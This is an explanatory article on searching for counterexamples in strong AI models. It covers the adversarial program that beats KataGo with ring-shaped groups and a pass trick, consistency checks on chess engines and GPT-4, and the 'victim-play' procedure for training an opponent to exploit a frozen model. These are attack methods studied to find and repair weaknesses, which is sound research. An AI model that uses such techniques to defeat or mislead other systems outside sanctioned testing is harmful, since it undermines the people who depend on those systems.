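# Searching for counterexamples that reveal missing concepts in strong AI models

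## Why near-perfect test scores can hide a missing concept

Counterexample search means deliberately looking for inputs on which a generally competent AI model gives a clearly wrong answer. Its best-known success comes from the board game Go. KataGo, a freely available Go program, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program that beats KataGo in most games but loses to human beginners. It wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which KataGo then fails to defend.

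### Average and worst cases

Average-case performance is how well a model does on the inputs it usually meets, and worst-case performance is how well it does on the inputs least favorable to it. A test score measures the average case. It is the share of a collection of exam questions, photographs or game records that the model gets right. If some family of inputs makes up one ten-thousandth of that material, a test of ten thousand items will contain about one member of it. A model that fails on the entire family then loses about a hundredth of a percentage point, which a reader of the score could not distinguish from the effect of an error in the answer key.

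Such a family is rare only in the material the testers collected, and anyone who knows about it can produce as many members as they like. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) point out in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that large ring-shaped groups seldom arise in human games of Go. Yet a simple strategy produces them reliably. Heavy use does not fill this gap in testing, because users mostly supply the same kinds of ordinary inputs. Professionals and enthusiasts had played and studied with KataGo since 2019, but Wang's team knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

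Go programs evidently have this problem too, though there were good reasons to expect them to escape it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) lists several: the programs outplay humans by a wide margin, an opponent has only a limited set of legal moves, and the game is a contest in which every weakness makes somebody lose. In theory, idealized versions of self-play, in which a program improves by playing against itself, also provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real programs appear to fall short of that ideal.

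They also violate an assumption behind ratings. A single number for playing strength makes sense only if A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. Here the new program beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and a novice beats the new program. Wang and colleagues take this cycle as a sign that their program wins by exploiting a specific weakness rather than by playing better Go.

They concede that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so the result is weak evidence of how common such gaps are in other models. But it does refute the general claim that a model with enough average-case skill will also be reliable in the worst case.

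### An adder that drops a carry

An imaginary adding machine illustrates this kind of gap. It adds whole numbers the way schools teach, column by column from the right. When a column comes to ten or more, the machine writes down the last digit and carries one to the next column. Its only flaw is that it follows a carry through three columns and then drops it.

The machine correctly answers 72,627 for 47,386 + 25,241, where each carry moves one column and stops. For 45,278 + 14,725, it answers 50,003 instead of 60,003. The units add to 13, so 1 carries to the tens. That carry raises the tens, hundreds and thousands from 9 to 10 in turn, but the machine doesn't add the last carry to the ten-thousands. If 14,725 is changed to 14,715, the carry stops in the tens column, and the machine correctly answers 59,993.

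On random pairs of five-digit numbers this machine scores above 99.9 percent, because long chains of carries are rare.

The school method is a *general algorithm*, a procedure that gives the right answer on every input of the task. The machine runs a *heuristic*, a rule that gives the right answer on common inputs and fails on some others. Its failures come from a *missing concept*, a distinction that the task requires and that the model does not compute or use, so that it fails across a whole family of inputs. The machine needs to distinguish a column that receives a carry from one that does not, however far the carry has come. It cannot do this beyond three columns, so every sum with a longer chain of carries goes wrong in the same way, and anyone who has spotted the pattern can construct new failures.

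A second machine might carry perfectly but have one corrupted entry in its memory, so that it gets one particular sum wrong and all the neighboring sums right. This machine has a fault, but it isn't missing a concept. Both machines could easily get full marks on a test of a thousand random sums, and only the pattern of their errors distinguishes them.

A learned model can end up like the first machine even if nothing went wrong in its training. If the training sums contain no chain longer than three columns, the heuristic and the general algorithm fit them equally well.

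### What this means for claims about a network's insides

The distinction matters most in interpretability, where researchers study a network's internal numbers to work out what procedure it follows. Suppose a researcher examines a network that behaves like the faulty adder, and finds one component that detects columns that total ten or more and another that carries a one to the left. The researcher concludes that the network performs school addition. When checking this on a thousand random sums, the researcher can expect about one wrong answer, which most people would put down to noise.

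The explanation is still false, because it predicts 60,003 where the network outputs 50,003. The researcher has correctly described real components, but has drawn a conclusion about every possible sum from evidence about only the common ones. Testing another thousand random sums would add very little, but a single sum built to contain a four-column carry would show that the explanation is wrong. A researcher who instead proposes that the network runs a heuristic can predict where it should fail and test those cases.

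It is also possible to conclude too much from a model's failures. Tseng and colleagues write that the best Go programs "fail to represent" ring shapes, a feature that amateurs learn easily. Lost games alone support only the narrower claim that the programs don't use such a feature properly when they judge a position. A network might compute the feature but give it no weight. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum explainer of the attack, leaves open whether KataGo has nearly the right concept with a bug or two, or a great many slightly miscalibrated rules. Either problem could lose the same games, but the two would need different repairs.

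### Groups, eyes and ranks in Go

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 by 19. Stones never move once placed, but they can be captured and removed. The player who occupies or surrounds more intersections at the end wins. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game.

Stones of one color that touch along the grid lines form a *group*. An empty point next to a group is a *liberty*. A lone stone in the open has four liberties. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

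A player can protect a group by enclosing empty points, called *eyes*. The rules generally forbid placing a stone where it would have no liberties, unless the move captures something. An opponent can therefore capture a group with only one eye by filling all its outside liberties and then playing in the eye, its last liberty. To capture a group with two separate eyes, the opponent would have to fill both at once, which is impossible. Players call a group *alive* if it can count on two eyes and *dead* if it cannot avoid capture, even while its stones are still on the board. Much of the skill in Go is judging, many moves ahead, whether a group will live or die.

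Sometimes two opposing groups surround each other and neither has two eyes. They then race to capture each other, and in simple cases you can tell who will win by counting liberties. If each group has four liberties, whoever moves first wins. If one has five and the other has four, the group with five wins even if the other side moves first.

These rules are the same for groups of every shape. A *cyclic group*, which forms a closed loop around other stones, needs eyes and liberties like any other group. A beginner who can count them already has the knowledge needed for the position.

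Amateur Go ranks start with the *kyu* grades, which count down from about 30 for a newcomer to 1, and continue with the *dan* grades, which count up from 1. Professionals have a separate dan scale that ends at 9. A difference of one amateur rank equals roughly one *handicap stone*, an extra stone the weaker player has on the board from the start. Wang and colleagues ran their program on a public Go server for a month. It played more than 2,300 games and settled at around 17 kyu, which is novice level.

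Handicaps also show roughly how much stronger KataGo is than human players. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one while receiving two stones in each game. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, Shin began the deciding game 18.5 points ahead on the board with an estimated 99 percent chance of winning, and KataGo had only 20 seconds a move. Even with these advantages, people in the Go world thought before the match that a single win would be a success for Shin.

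Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on Wang's team, learned the ring strategy from the new program's games and used it to beat a top KataGo bot while giving the bot nine stones. A human professional with nine extra stones would win almost every game against any opponent.

### How self-play programs choose a move

KataGo follows the design of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to the AlphaGo program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It combines a neural network with a *tree search*, which looks ahead before the program moves. The network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win.

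The search grows a tree of possible continuations, starting from the position on the board. At each step it walks down the tree, choosing one move after another, until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the search adds the position to the tree. Programmers measure the amount of search in *visits*, the number of positions examined per move. At each fork where the program itself is to play, the search follows the move with the highest value of

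average estimate + α × p × √(N − 1) / (1 + n)

The average estimate covers all the positions already examined after that move. The network's probability for the move is p, N is the number of positions examined from the fork onward, n is the number examined after this move, and α is a constant. The first term favors moves that have turned out well so far. The second favors moves that the network rates highly and the search has hardly tried, and it shrinks as n grows. On the opponent's turn, the search subtracts the second term and follows the move with the lowest total. When the visits run out, the program picks a move at random, with higher odds for the moves it examined most.

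The program trains through self-play, playing many games against a copy of itself. After each batch of games, the network learns to predict the moves that the search preferred and the winner of each game. A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better examples to learn from. Gleave and colleagues explain that self-play also provides an opponent of suitable strength at every stage.

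Even a little search makes KataGo much stronger. Wang and colleagues estimate that the best KataGo network of 2022 played like a weak professional without search, would have ranked among the top 500 players in the world with 8 visits a move, and was superhuman beyond about 128. At 512 visits, they put it more than 600 rating points above the best human, which corresponds to winning about 97 games in 100. These estimates link results between different programs and assume that ratings order players consistently. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary opponents but fails against an opponent trained to exploit KataGo.

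Self-play can leave a gap because the training games contain only positions that two copies of the same program reach. If neither copy ever attacks a ring in the right way, the network never trains on a loss that would correct its estimate that rings are safe. Tseng and colleagues think this is a likely cause of the weakness. It remains a conjecture because they reached it by elimination, after building a strong program on a different type of network and finding that it lost to the same attack.

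Tree search does not easily repair the error, because it averages estimates from the same network. If the network rates the ring as safe in every position before the capture, averaging a thousand of those positions gives the same wrong answer. The search gets correct estimates only when it reaches positions where the capture is complete or very close, and reaching them may require moves that the network considers unlikely. Searching more positions reaches further down the tree and reduces KataGo's losses, but Wang and colleagues found that their program still won most of its games when KataGo examined ten million positions before every move.

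## Deciding what counts as a counterexample

A *counterexample* is a legitimate input to which the model gives a clearly wrong answer. Researchers have disagreed about what counts as "legitimate" and "clearly wrong", even for the same Go program. It is best to settle both terms before searching, because once a failure turns up, the people who found it have a reason to count it and the model's developers have a reason not to.

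### Which inputs are legitimate

In Go, testers could accept counterexamples on any legal board, only on boards that come up in play, or only on boards that could arise from the moves of the *victim*, the model under test. The right choice depends on the claim. Any legal board can refute the claim that a network has learned to count liberties, but a board that KataGo's moves would never allow can't refute the claim that nobody can beat KataGo.

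In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) added one or two "meaningless" stones to positions from recorded games. To find these stones automatically, they used an "examiner", a strong KataGo network with 800 visits a move. A stone was meaningless if adding it, without using up either player's turn, changed the examiner's estimate of a player's chance of winning by at most 10 percentage points. They also placed stones only in territory that one side already held.

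In one of their tests, Lan's team counted a failure only if the victim chose a good move on the original board, then switched on the altered board to a move that lowered its winning chance by at least 50 points, even though the original move was still good there. In one game, KataGo with 50 visits correctly went to capture a large white group. After the team added two stones elsewhere, it rescued four of its own stones instead and let the white group live. With two added stones, the team found such a failure in 92 percent of games when KataGo played without tree search, and in 68 percent of a smaller set of 19 games when it had 50 visits.

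Wang and colleagues object that these inputs are unrealistic. KataGo's network receives the recent moves as well as the stones on the board, and the altered record implies that KataGo has just chosen to play a pointless move. They add that an attacker who could dictate KataGo's moves could win more easily, such as by making it resign.

Lan's results partly support the objection. Many of the failures depended on which move came last. In the game above, even the network without tree search finds the capture if the record ends with a different move. When Lan and colleagues averaged the network's output over two orderings of the same moves, the attack's success rate with one added stone fell from 84 to 58 percent. The failures are still errors, because the best move hardly ever depends on the order in which the stones were played. They are good evidence of a fault in the network, but weak evidence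 that anyone could use it to win a game. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no systematic way to steer a program into these positions.

Wang's team set a stricter rule. Their *adversary*, the person or program looking for the victim's failures, can only place stones or pass, like any other player. KataGo therefore chooses half the moves that lead to every position, so it has had chances to avoid the positions where it fails. The adversary also gets *gray-box access*, meaning it can run the victim's network on any input but can't see its weights. Anyone who can run their own copy of a program has this access.

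### Where the right answer comes from

An *oracle* supplies the correct answer to compare with the model's. For addition, a calculator will do. For chess endings with seven pieces or fewer, published tables list the outcome of every position. In Go, an algorithm from 1976 can prove that the opponent could never capture certain groups of stones, even if their owner passed on every turn. But most positions in the middle of a game have no exact solution, so testers turn to human experts or stronger programs.

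Experts may be unable to follow a superhuman program's choices. Lan's team showed 100 of their examples to three amateurs, ranked from 2 kyu to 5 dan. The amateurs quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90 cases, and in the other 10 after more thought. They recognized every losing move when the victim was a network without tree search, but only 70 percent when it used tree search, because those errors were subtler. A tester who counts only the errors that people can confirm will therefore count fewer as the victim gets stronger, even if it makes just as many.

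A stronger program avoids that problem but may make the same mistake as the victim, especially if it is the same network with more tree search. Lan's team reduced this risk by making the examiner consider the move that had been best before they added the stones. Wang's team found that even much more search may not correct the mistake. They took five games that KataGo had lost with a million visits a move, and a Go expert found the last position in each from which it could still have won. Given a billion visits in each position, KataGo chose a losing move in all five, so using it as the oracle would have led them to count those errors as correct moves.

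### Consistency checks when nobody knows the answer

Sometimes there is no usable oracle for single answers, but a tester can still find answers that contradict each other. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, express such a rule as

if P(x₁, x₂, …), then Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

Here f is the model, P is a relation between inputs that a person can verify, and Q is a relation that must hold between the correct answers whenever P does. For example, a team's chance of winning a tournament cannot exceed its chance of surviving the first round. If the model's forecasts break this rule, at least one of them is wrong, though the rule does not show which.

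They tried four such rules on Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program that resembles AlphaZero. Leela rates a position from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). If the chance of a draw stays the same, a rating 0.5 higher means the chance of winning is 25 percentage points higher.

- Without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board should not change the rating.
- If a player has only one legal move, making it should not change that player's prospects.
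- Playing the move that the program itself recommends should not change them much either.
- Swapping the White and Black positions should give the same rating to the player whose turn it is.

The team tested the first rule on 200,000 randomly generated boards and the last three on 400,000 positions from master games. Leela had 400 visits per position. The table shows the share of positions where the two ratings differed by more than each amount.

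| Change to the position | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 | More than 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect the board | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Play the recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Play the only legal move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
| Swap White and Black | 0.4% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% |

Leela was nearly always consistent, but about 180 of the 200,000 boards (0.09 percent) produced large contradictions. In one position from a master game, it gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to zero because White could now force checkmate. Here we can tell that the first answer was wrong, since the recommended move was a blunder.

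The number of failures depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.05, about a fifth of the rotated boards count as failures, and at 0.75 only one in 5,000 does. Small differences are not always errors. After a recommended move, the game is one step nearer its end and slightly less uncertain, so even a good program's rating will shift a little.

More tree search reduced failures, but slowly. Eight times as many visits cut the number of failures on the recommended-move rule by a factor of between 3 and 6.6, depending on the threshold. Deliberate searching found large failures more often than random sampling did. With 1,600 visits, random sampling produced a difference above 0.5 on 0.05 percent of rotated boards, while a procedure that repeatedly modified the most inconsistent boards reached 0.2 to 0.5 percent over three runs. Because the procedure chose boards for their inconsistency, its higher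 figures measure how productive it was. They are not *failure rates*, the share of inputs drawn from a stated distribution on which the model is wrong.

Equally strong programs can differ in consistency. Stockfish, another superhuman chess program, can rate positions with either a neural network or an older formula that experts wrote by hand. When the team matched the two versions for playing strength, the older formula was more consistent, but it had to search about 50 times as many positions per move to match the neural network. With equal amounts of tree search, the formula lost its advantage and did much worse on the rotated boards.

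Passing a consistency check is much weaker evidence than failing one, because a model can be consistently wrong. If a Go program misjudges ring-shaped groups, it may well misjudge them the same way however the tester turns the board. KataGo averages its move probabilities over rotated and reflected copies of the position, which would hide many contradictions between orientations.

Improvement on one rule also does not necessarily carry over to another. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4, a language model from 2023, how likely various events were to happen and how likely they were not to happen. In 10.9 percent of pairs, the sum of the two probabilities differed from one by more than 0.2. Telling the model to consider the opposite question first reduced this to 2.9 percent, but large disagreements between rewordings of the same question rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent.

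### Telling a gap from greater strength

In a game, the result can serve as the oracle, but a win alone does not show that the loser has a gap, because the winner may be a better player. Wang's team therefore looked for a cycle of wins, which they call *non-transitivity*, like the one among their program, KataGo and a novice. To show it, a tester needs a baseline player (the novice) who loses to the victim (KataGo) but beats the adversary (their program).

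Tony Wang, a member of the team and a Go novice, was the baseline for its first adversary. He beat it twice, by more than 250 points each time on a board with 361 intersections, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website. One weakness of the test is that the adversary plans its moves by simulating its opponent, and it was simulating KataGo rather than a human, so it might have done better with an accurate model of Wang. The team doubts that this would have changed the result, because its adversaries do poorly even against versions of KataGo that they did not train on.

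Whether a tester finds a cycle also depends on the choice of baseline. Kellin Pelrine, the strong amateur who beat KataGo with the ring strategy, would presumably also beat a novice, so there is no cycle with a novice as the baseline. A professional who can beat Pelrine but not KataGo would complete one. An adversary may therefore be exploiting a gap even if the tester finds no cycle.

The second safeguard is a limit on computing power, since otherwise an "attack" could consist of training KataGo for longer or giving it more tree search. Wang's team trained their first adversary with the equivalent of about 20 days on one graphics processor, about 0.13 percent of the nearly 16,000 days used to train KataGo. Using little computing power is not enough by itself, though. The team say they would hesitate to call it an attack if someone found a more efficient way to train a better all-round player.

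### The pass attack

This predecessor of the adversary that attacks rings met both requirements, but people still dispute what it showed. It won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without tree search. It claimed one corner, let KataGo surround the rest of the board, and scattered a few weak stones there. KataGo then passed, and the adversary passed too, ending the game.

The adversary won because of how the game was scored. Human players normally agree at the end which stones are dead and remove them. Tromp-Taylor rules, which suit computers because they require no such agreement, treat every stone still on the board as alive. An empty area counts for a player only if it borders no enemy stones. The adversary got points for its corner, while its stray stones kept much of KataGo's territory from counting.

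Lan's team complained that games are not usually decided this way, and that the adversary loses under realistic scoring. Several people made the same complaint in *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, a forum discussion of the result. Some thought KataGo had trained under different rules and was right to pass.

Wang's team replied that KataGo had trained under several sets of rules, the most common being a version of Tromp-Taylor, and that its network receives the current rules as an input. That version removes some dead stones automatically, but only from areas whose surrounding groups are provably safe from capture, and the groups in the disputed games were not. One critic in the forum withdrew the objection after working through this definition. The team had also switched off KataGo's optional features for passing as humans do. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and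 lost in 247. After its last move, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 percent and predicted a win by about 134 points on average, although it was one move from losing by about 86.

Tree search provides further evidence against the rules explanation. Under the same rules, the trick stopped working when KataGo used 32 or more visits, because it could then search far enough ahead to find that two passes would lose. The network's estimate was therefore wrong under the rules it was using.

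But this also limits what the attack shows. As one forum participant argued, the network is meant to suggest moves for the tree search, and hardly anyone uses KataGo with so few visits. The pass attack is a sound counterexample to the claim that the network judges positions correctly under its training rules, but it does not refute the claim that KataGo, as people normally use it, plays reliably under human rules.

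The team then repaired KataGo by hand, barring it from passing until its only legal moves were inside territory it could not lose. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the repaired program, which confirmed that its earlier wins had depended on KataGo passing too early. The repair barely affected KataGo's strength. Without tree search, the repaired version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original.

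The repair created a new fault. In a standoff called *seki*, whichever side plays first loses its stones, so both should pass. The repaired KataGo could not pass, and another adversary learned to set up such standoffs. That adversary lost to the original KataGo, so the fault was in the repair, not the network. The team then trained a further adversary against the repaired version, and this one discovered the ring attack, which also works against the original and does not depend on passing.

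### A checklist before searching

- State the claim under test, including the rules and the number of visits.
- Say which inputs count, and who or what could bring them about.
- Name the oracle, and consider whether it could make the same mistake as the model.
- Fix the size of error that counts as a failure.
- For a game, choose the baseline player and cap the computing power that the adversary can use in training and in play.
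- If testers modify the model, try every counterexample on the original too.

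## Blind spots in game engines found by human experts

Before Wang's team trained an adversary against KataGo, people knew of several kinds of position that Go programs handle badly. The team compiled a list, largely from conversations with David Wu, KataGo's creator. KataGo already had manual fixes for most of these positions.

### Ladders

A *ladder* is often the first tactic a Go beginner learns. When a group has one liberty left, the defender adds a stone to give it two, and the attacker fills one of them. The defender again has only one way to escape, and the attacker has only one way to keep up the threat. This repeats diagonally across the board, often for dozens of moves. If the ladder runs into the edge of the board or the attacker's stones, the defender loses the whole chain. If it reaches one of the defender's own stones, the chain usually escapes and leaves the attacker badly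 overextended.

A person can read a ladder in Go by tracing its diagonal across the board. This is harder for programs, partly because a single stone on the far side can reverse the outcome, so two boards that look identical around the fight may require opposite moves. The tree search must also follow one line of play to its end, dozens of moves away, while its formula keeps assigning some visits to other moves at each step. Wang and colleagues report that many different programs misread ladders. These errors are most common early in training and with little tree search, but they still occur with thousands of visits per move.

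In *go lives*, an interview with the American Go teacher Nate Morse, Lantz recalls the Go author Kageyama telling learners who wanted a rule of thumb for ladders that there isn't one, and that they have to work through the moves one at a time. In other words, reading a ladder requires a general algorithm. KataGo has one in hand-written code, which works out which stones a ladder can capture and gives the network the answer as an extra input.

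### Large groups, a difficult opening and mirror play

Programs also sometimes fail to detect that a group is one or two moves from capture. The known cases involve very large groups in slightly unusual situations that an intermediate player would easily judge correctly. KataGo again relies on conventional code, which counts liberties and passes the counts to the network. KataGo already had this code when Wang's team attacked it, but the network still misjudged rings.

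The third weakness involves Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger, one of the most complicated *joseki* (standard sequences of opening moves, usually in one corner). Some of its variations require unusual moves, and a player who misses them falls behind. The repair was to add a large collection of these variations to KataGo's training. Other programs still played some of them poorly when Wang and colleagues wrote their survey.

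In mirror play, one player copies every move of the other on the opposite side of the board. Training doesn't usually include such games, so a program may have no plan for breaking the symmetry. But an ordinary good move might happen to break it during most of the game, so mirroring wins only occasionally. The survey doesn't include a fix for this blind spot.

Programmers could repair the flaws involving ladders and liberties by writing code that computes the right answer. The developers had no such code for the Flying Dagger, but they could collect examples. Wang and colleagues point out that programmers can't hard-code a solution to a flaw nobody has noticed, and that some known flaws are too difficult to hard-code.

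### Early sightings of looped groups

After news of the attack spread, Wu, posting as lightvector, explained in the Go forum thread *Ars Technica article about go* that the ring weakness had already been noticed. A couple of years earlier, he had tested ELF and Leela Zero, two Go programs that other groups had trained independently of KataGo, and both had a lot of trouble with cyclic groups. He described the problem as a known and frequent misjudgment in AlphaZero-type programs, comparable to ladders.

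Players call one such shape a *two-headed dragon*. Normally an eye is "false" if the opponent can destroy it by capturing some of the stones around it. When a group forms a loop, those stones may be connected to the rest of the group around the other side, so two eyes that look false can keep the group alive. A player has to notice the loop to judge the group correctly.

Wu suspected that the networks count the same liberties repeatedly as they go around the loop. He estimated that this method would give the right answer on more than 99.9 percent of the data from natural games. When the method is wrong, the group often survives anyway, so the error has no consequence.

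An expert had identified the family of inputs and found the same error in several independent programs. According to Wang and colleagues, nobody knew that an opponent could exploit it consistently. They hadn't heard of the weakness until after their adversary found it. It is much easier to find that a network misjudges a position than to find a way to steer a strong opponent into that position from an empty board.

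Wang and colleagues argue that the ring weakness differs from the others on their list because it combines three properties: it affects the best programs even when they use a lot of tree search, it consistently gives the attacker a winning advantage, and it doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves. Mirror play doesn't consistently give the attacker a winning advantage, and the Flying Dagger depends on an exact sequence of moves. Checking for these properties in any weakness an expert reports helps show whether it can be used to win games.

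### A position built by hand

An expert can also construct a position to make an engine err. Wang's team built one in which Black, who moves first, has several separate columns of stones and White has a large group on the right. If Black joins the columns, they surround the white group and Black can capture it and win.

Black can always do this. Neighboring columns have two empty points between them, and Black can connect the columns by playing on either one. If White plays on one of the points, Black plays on the other. If White plays anywhere else, Black connects any two columns that are still separate. Black loses only by failing to answer when White plays on one of these points, which lets White fill both.

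Yet when KataGo played this position against a copy of itself, Black lost 40 percent of the time. The simple strategy also proves that Black should win, so no stronger program has to act as the oracle.

Wang and colleagues suspect the strategy is hard because Black must play it perfectly over a long stretch. Even a small error rate could cause many losses. For illustration, if Black had to make 20 correct replies and had an independent 2.5 percent chance of missing each one, it would lose about 40 percent of games (1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 0.40). So the losses don't show whether KataGo lacks the idea that the two points are interchangeable or usually acts on that idea and occasionally slips. A tester could help distinguish these explanations by varying the number of gaps and measuring how quickly losses increase.

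The position looks nothing like a normal game, and KataGo would probably never allow it to arise, so it doesn't give an opponent a way to win.

### Closed positions and fortresses in chess

Chess players have found similar gaps. In a *closed* position, interlocked pawns block much of the board, and a plan may take dozens of moves to have any effect. In a *fortress*, the weaker side has a barrier that the stronger side cannot break, however many extra pieces it has. A program that relies on counting material and searching a limited number of moves ahead can badly misjudge both, because its search reaches no capture or checkmate that would correct its estimate.

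The American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura exploited this in 2008 to beat Rybka, then one of the strongest chess programs, in a fast game that lasted 271 moves. He kept the position closed, gave up some material and moved his pieces back and forth. A player can claim a draw after each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Rybka rated its position as better, so it avoided the draw by making a pawn move that opened the board, and Nakamura broke through. The short time limit restricted Rybka's search, so the game is weaker evidence of how it would have played with hours to search.

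In 2017 the physicist Roger Penrose publicized a position in which White has only a king and four pawns, while Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and some pawns. Chess programs rated this as winning for Black. But the queen and rooks are stuck behind Black's own pawns, and all three bishops move on dark squares. White can draw by keeping the king on light squares, where no bishop can attack it. A person who notices the color of the bishops can see this without calculating any moves. Despite the wrong rating, a program playing White might not lose, since it could still draw by shuffling its king.

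Such puzzles can also serve as a test set. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) trained a team of AlphaZero players to play in different styles and used a planning method to choose between them. The team solved twice as many challenging puzzles as AlphaZero alone, including positions of Penrose's type. This suggests that some gaps depend on which ideas a program happened to explore in training, and that a different player trained in much the same way may not share them.

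### Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo

A human win over a strong program doesn't always involve a blind spot. Shin Jin-seo's victory in July 2026 seems to have come from ordinary good play and a two-stone handicap. When Lantz asked whether the ring weakness had played any part, Morse replied that it was "not at all part of how Shin Jinseo won".

Shin lost the first game. KataGo made a strange move near the start, which he took as a sign that it would play to exploit him instead of choosing the best moves. By Morse's account, Shin then played too defensively and tried to make up for it by starting a fight in the center.

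Shin opened the second game with the Flying Dagger, for which the reports give reasons other than attacking a known weakness. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese news report, says he wanted to fill as much of the board as possible early on, so that KataGo would have less room to catch up. Morse says that Shin had memorized the sequence from KataGo's own answers. He was relying on KataGo's knowledge of the opening, not on a gap in it. A hard fight followed in the middle of the game, and Shin said afterwards that at one point he thought he was losing. He won by 4.5 points.

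Shin won the third game by 11.5 points. Morse says he deliberately gave up some of his lead by choosing slightly worse moves that made the rest of the game simpler. Shin said he had played his own Go instead of imitating AI, according to 이데일리's *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026), a Korean news report.

The scores support Morse's reading. The handicap was worth about 18.5 points, so KataGo gained roughly 14 points on Shin in the second game and 7 in the third, which wasn't enough to win either. In a typical loss to the ring attack, by contrast, KataGo is winning until it loses one huge group.

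The organizers had also limited KataGo. It could not search during Shin's turns, and Morse says some of its handicap features were turned down. These features make KataGo play more aggressively, on the assumption that its opponent can't search as far ahead. Morse thinks it might have won the second game with them fully on. The match therefore provides some evidence of the difference in strength between Shin and this version of KataGo, but not of a missing concept.

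### Strengths and limits of expert probing

When experts find a weakness, they can usually explain it. For example, "Go programs misread ladders" is a hypothesis that anyone can test by setting up more ladders, and KataGo's developers used it to decide what code to write. An automated search may produce only lost games, and someone then has to work out what they have in common.

Testing a hand-built position also takes only a copy of the program and an idea, with no adversary to train. KataGo's users do some of this work for free. Morse describes an online community that collects positions KataGo gets wrong, usually complicated questions of whether a group will live or die, so that KataGo's developers can train it on them. When he comments on his championship games, Shin also sometimes points out KataGo recommendations that he believes are mistakes.

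But people find the weaknesses they can recognize. Morse believes that KataGo misjudges many other patterns, and sees no reason why humans should find them easy to understand. The ring became famous partly because people could easily understand it. A list of weaknesses found by experts will therefore contain too many simple shapes with familiar names, and too few errors that depend on combinations of features no player has thought about.

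Expert probing also doesn't measure how much of the game it has covered. If a grandmaster tries 50 ideas and three expose a failure, the program's failure rate can't be estimated at 6 percent, because the ideas were not a random sample. If none of the 50 had exposed a failure, the program might have been sound, or the grandmaster might have been looking in the wrong places. A record of the unsuccessful attempts would show where the grandmaster had looked, but not what nobody thought to try. Wang and colleagues conclude from their own list that the field needs automated methods for detecting weaknesses, because repairing them one at a time depends on someone noticing them first.

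## Training an opponent to find the weakness

Researchers can train a second program solely to beat the victim, without experts having to identify a weakness first. If the program learns to exploit one, it wins more often, and people can then study its games.

### Robots that win by lying down

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues tried this on simulated robots in *Adversarial Policies* (2019). In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Other researchers had already trained both robots through self-play for at least 680 million time steps. Gleave's team froze the runner's network and trained a new blocker against it.

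Freezing the victim turns the problem into a single-player task, because a runner that no longer learns is part of the adversary's environment. Any standard method of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, can then train the adversary. The team rewarded the adversary for a win and penalized it for a loss or a tie. Its training lasted 20 million time steps, less than 3 percent as many as the victim's, and took about eight hours on four processor cores.

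The new blocker won 86 percent of its games, compared with 47 percent for the ordinary one. It lay on the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, the team replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a fixed, typical starting position. This "masked" runner won 99 percent of its games against the adversary but lost 78 percent against the ordinary blocker, which was worse than before. The adversary had therefore won by affecting what the runner observed rather than by physically blocking it. Opponents that moved randomly or not at all won less than 1 percent of these games, so strange behavior alone did not explain the result.

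The method was less reliable in a sumo game, where a robot that falls over loses immediately. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One of the three victims fell over in 88 percent of games while trying to tackle it, but the adversary did worse against the other two than ordinary opponents did.

### A learned best response to AlphaZero

A *best response* is the strategy that does best against one fixed opponent, here called the victim. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) used AlphaZero's training method to learn an *approximate best response*, which may fall short of the true one. The adversary also used tree search and could use the victim's network to predict the victim's moves.

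Wang and colleagues report that this adversary won 90 percent of its Go games against a copy of AlphaZero without tree search, and 65 percent when the copy searched with 800 visits. They estimate that the copy with 800 visits played at a level between that of a top-300 human and slightly superhuman, so the result left open whether the method would work on a clearly superhuman program.

In an early version of the experiment, the Go adversary won much as the pass attack does. AlphaZero passed on an almost full board while predicting a certain win. Timbers and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaZero would have won under human scoring.

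### The procedure used against KataGo

Wang and colleagues combined the two approaches into a method they call *victim-play*:

1. Freeze the victim, including its network, its settings and the rules of the game.
2. Create a much smaller network with random weights for the adversary.
3. Have the adversary play many games against the victim, using a tree search that predicts the victim's replies.
4. Train the adversary's network to predict the moves its search preferred and the winner of each game, using only the positions where it was the adversary's turn.
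5. When the adversary wins often enough, switch to a stronger victim and repeat.

The fourth step is the main difference from self-play. A network that also trained on the victim's moves would learn to imitate the victim, including the mistakes the network is supposed to exploit.

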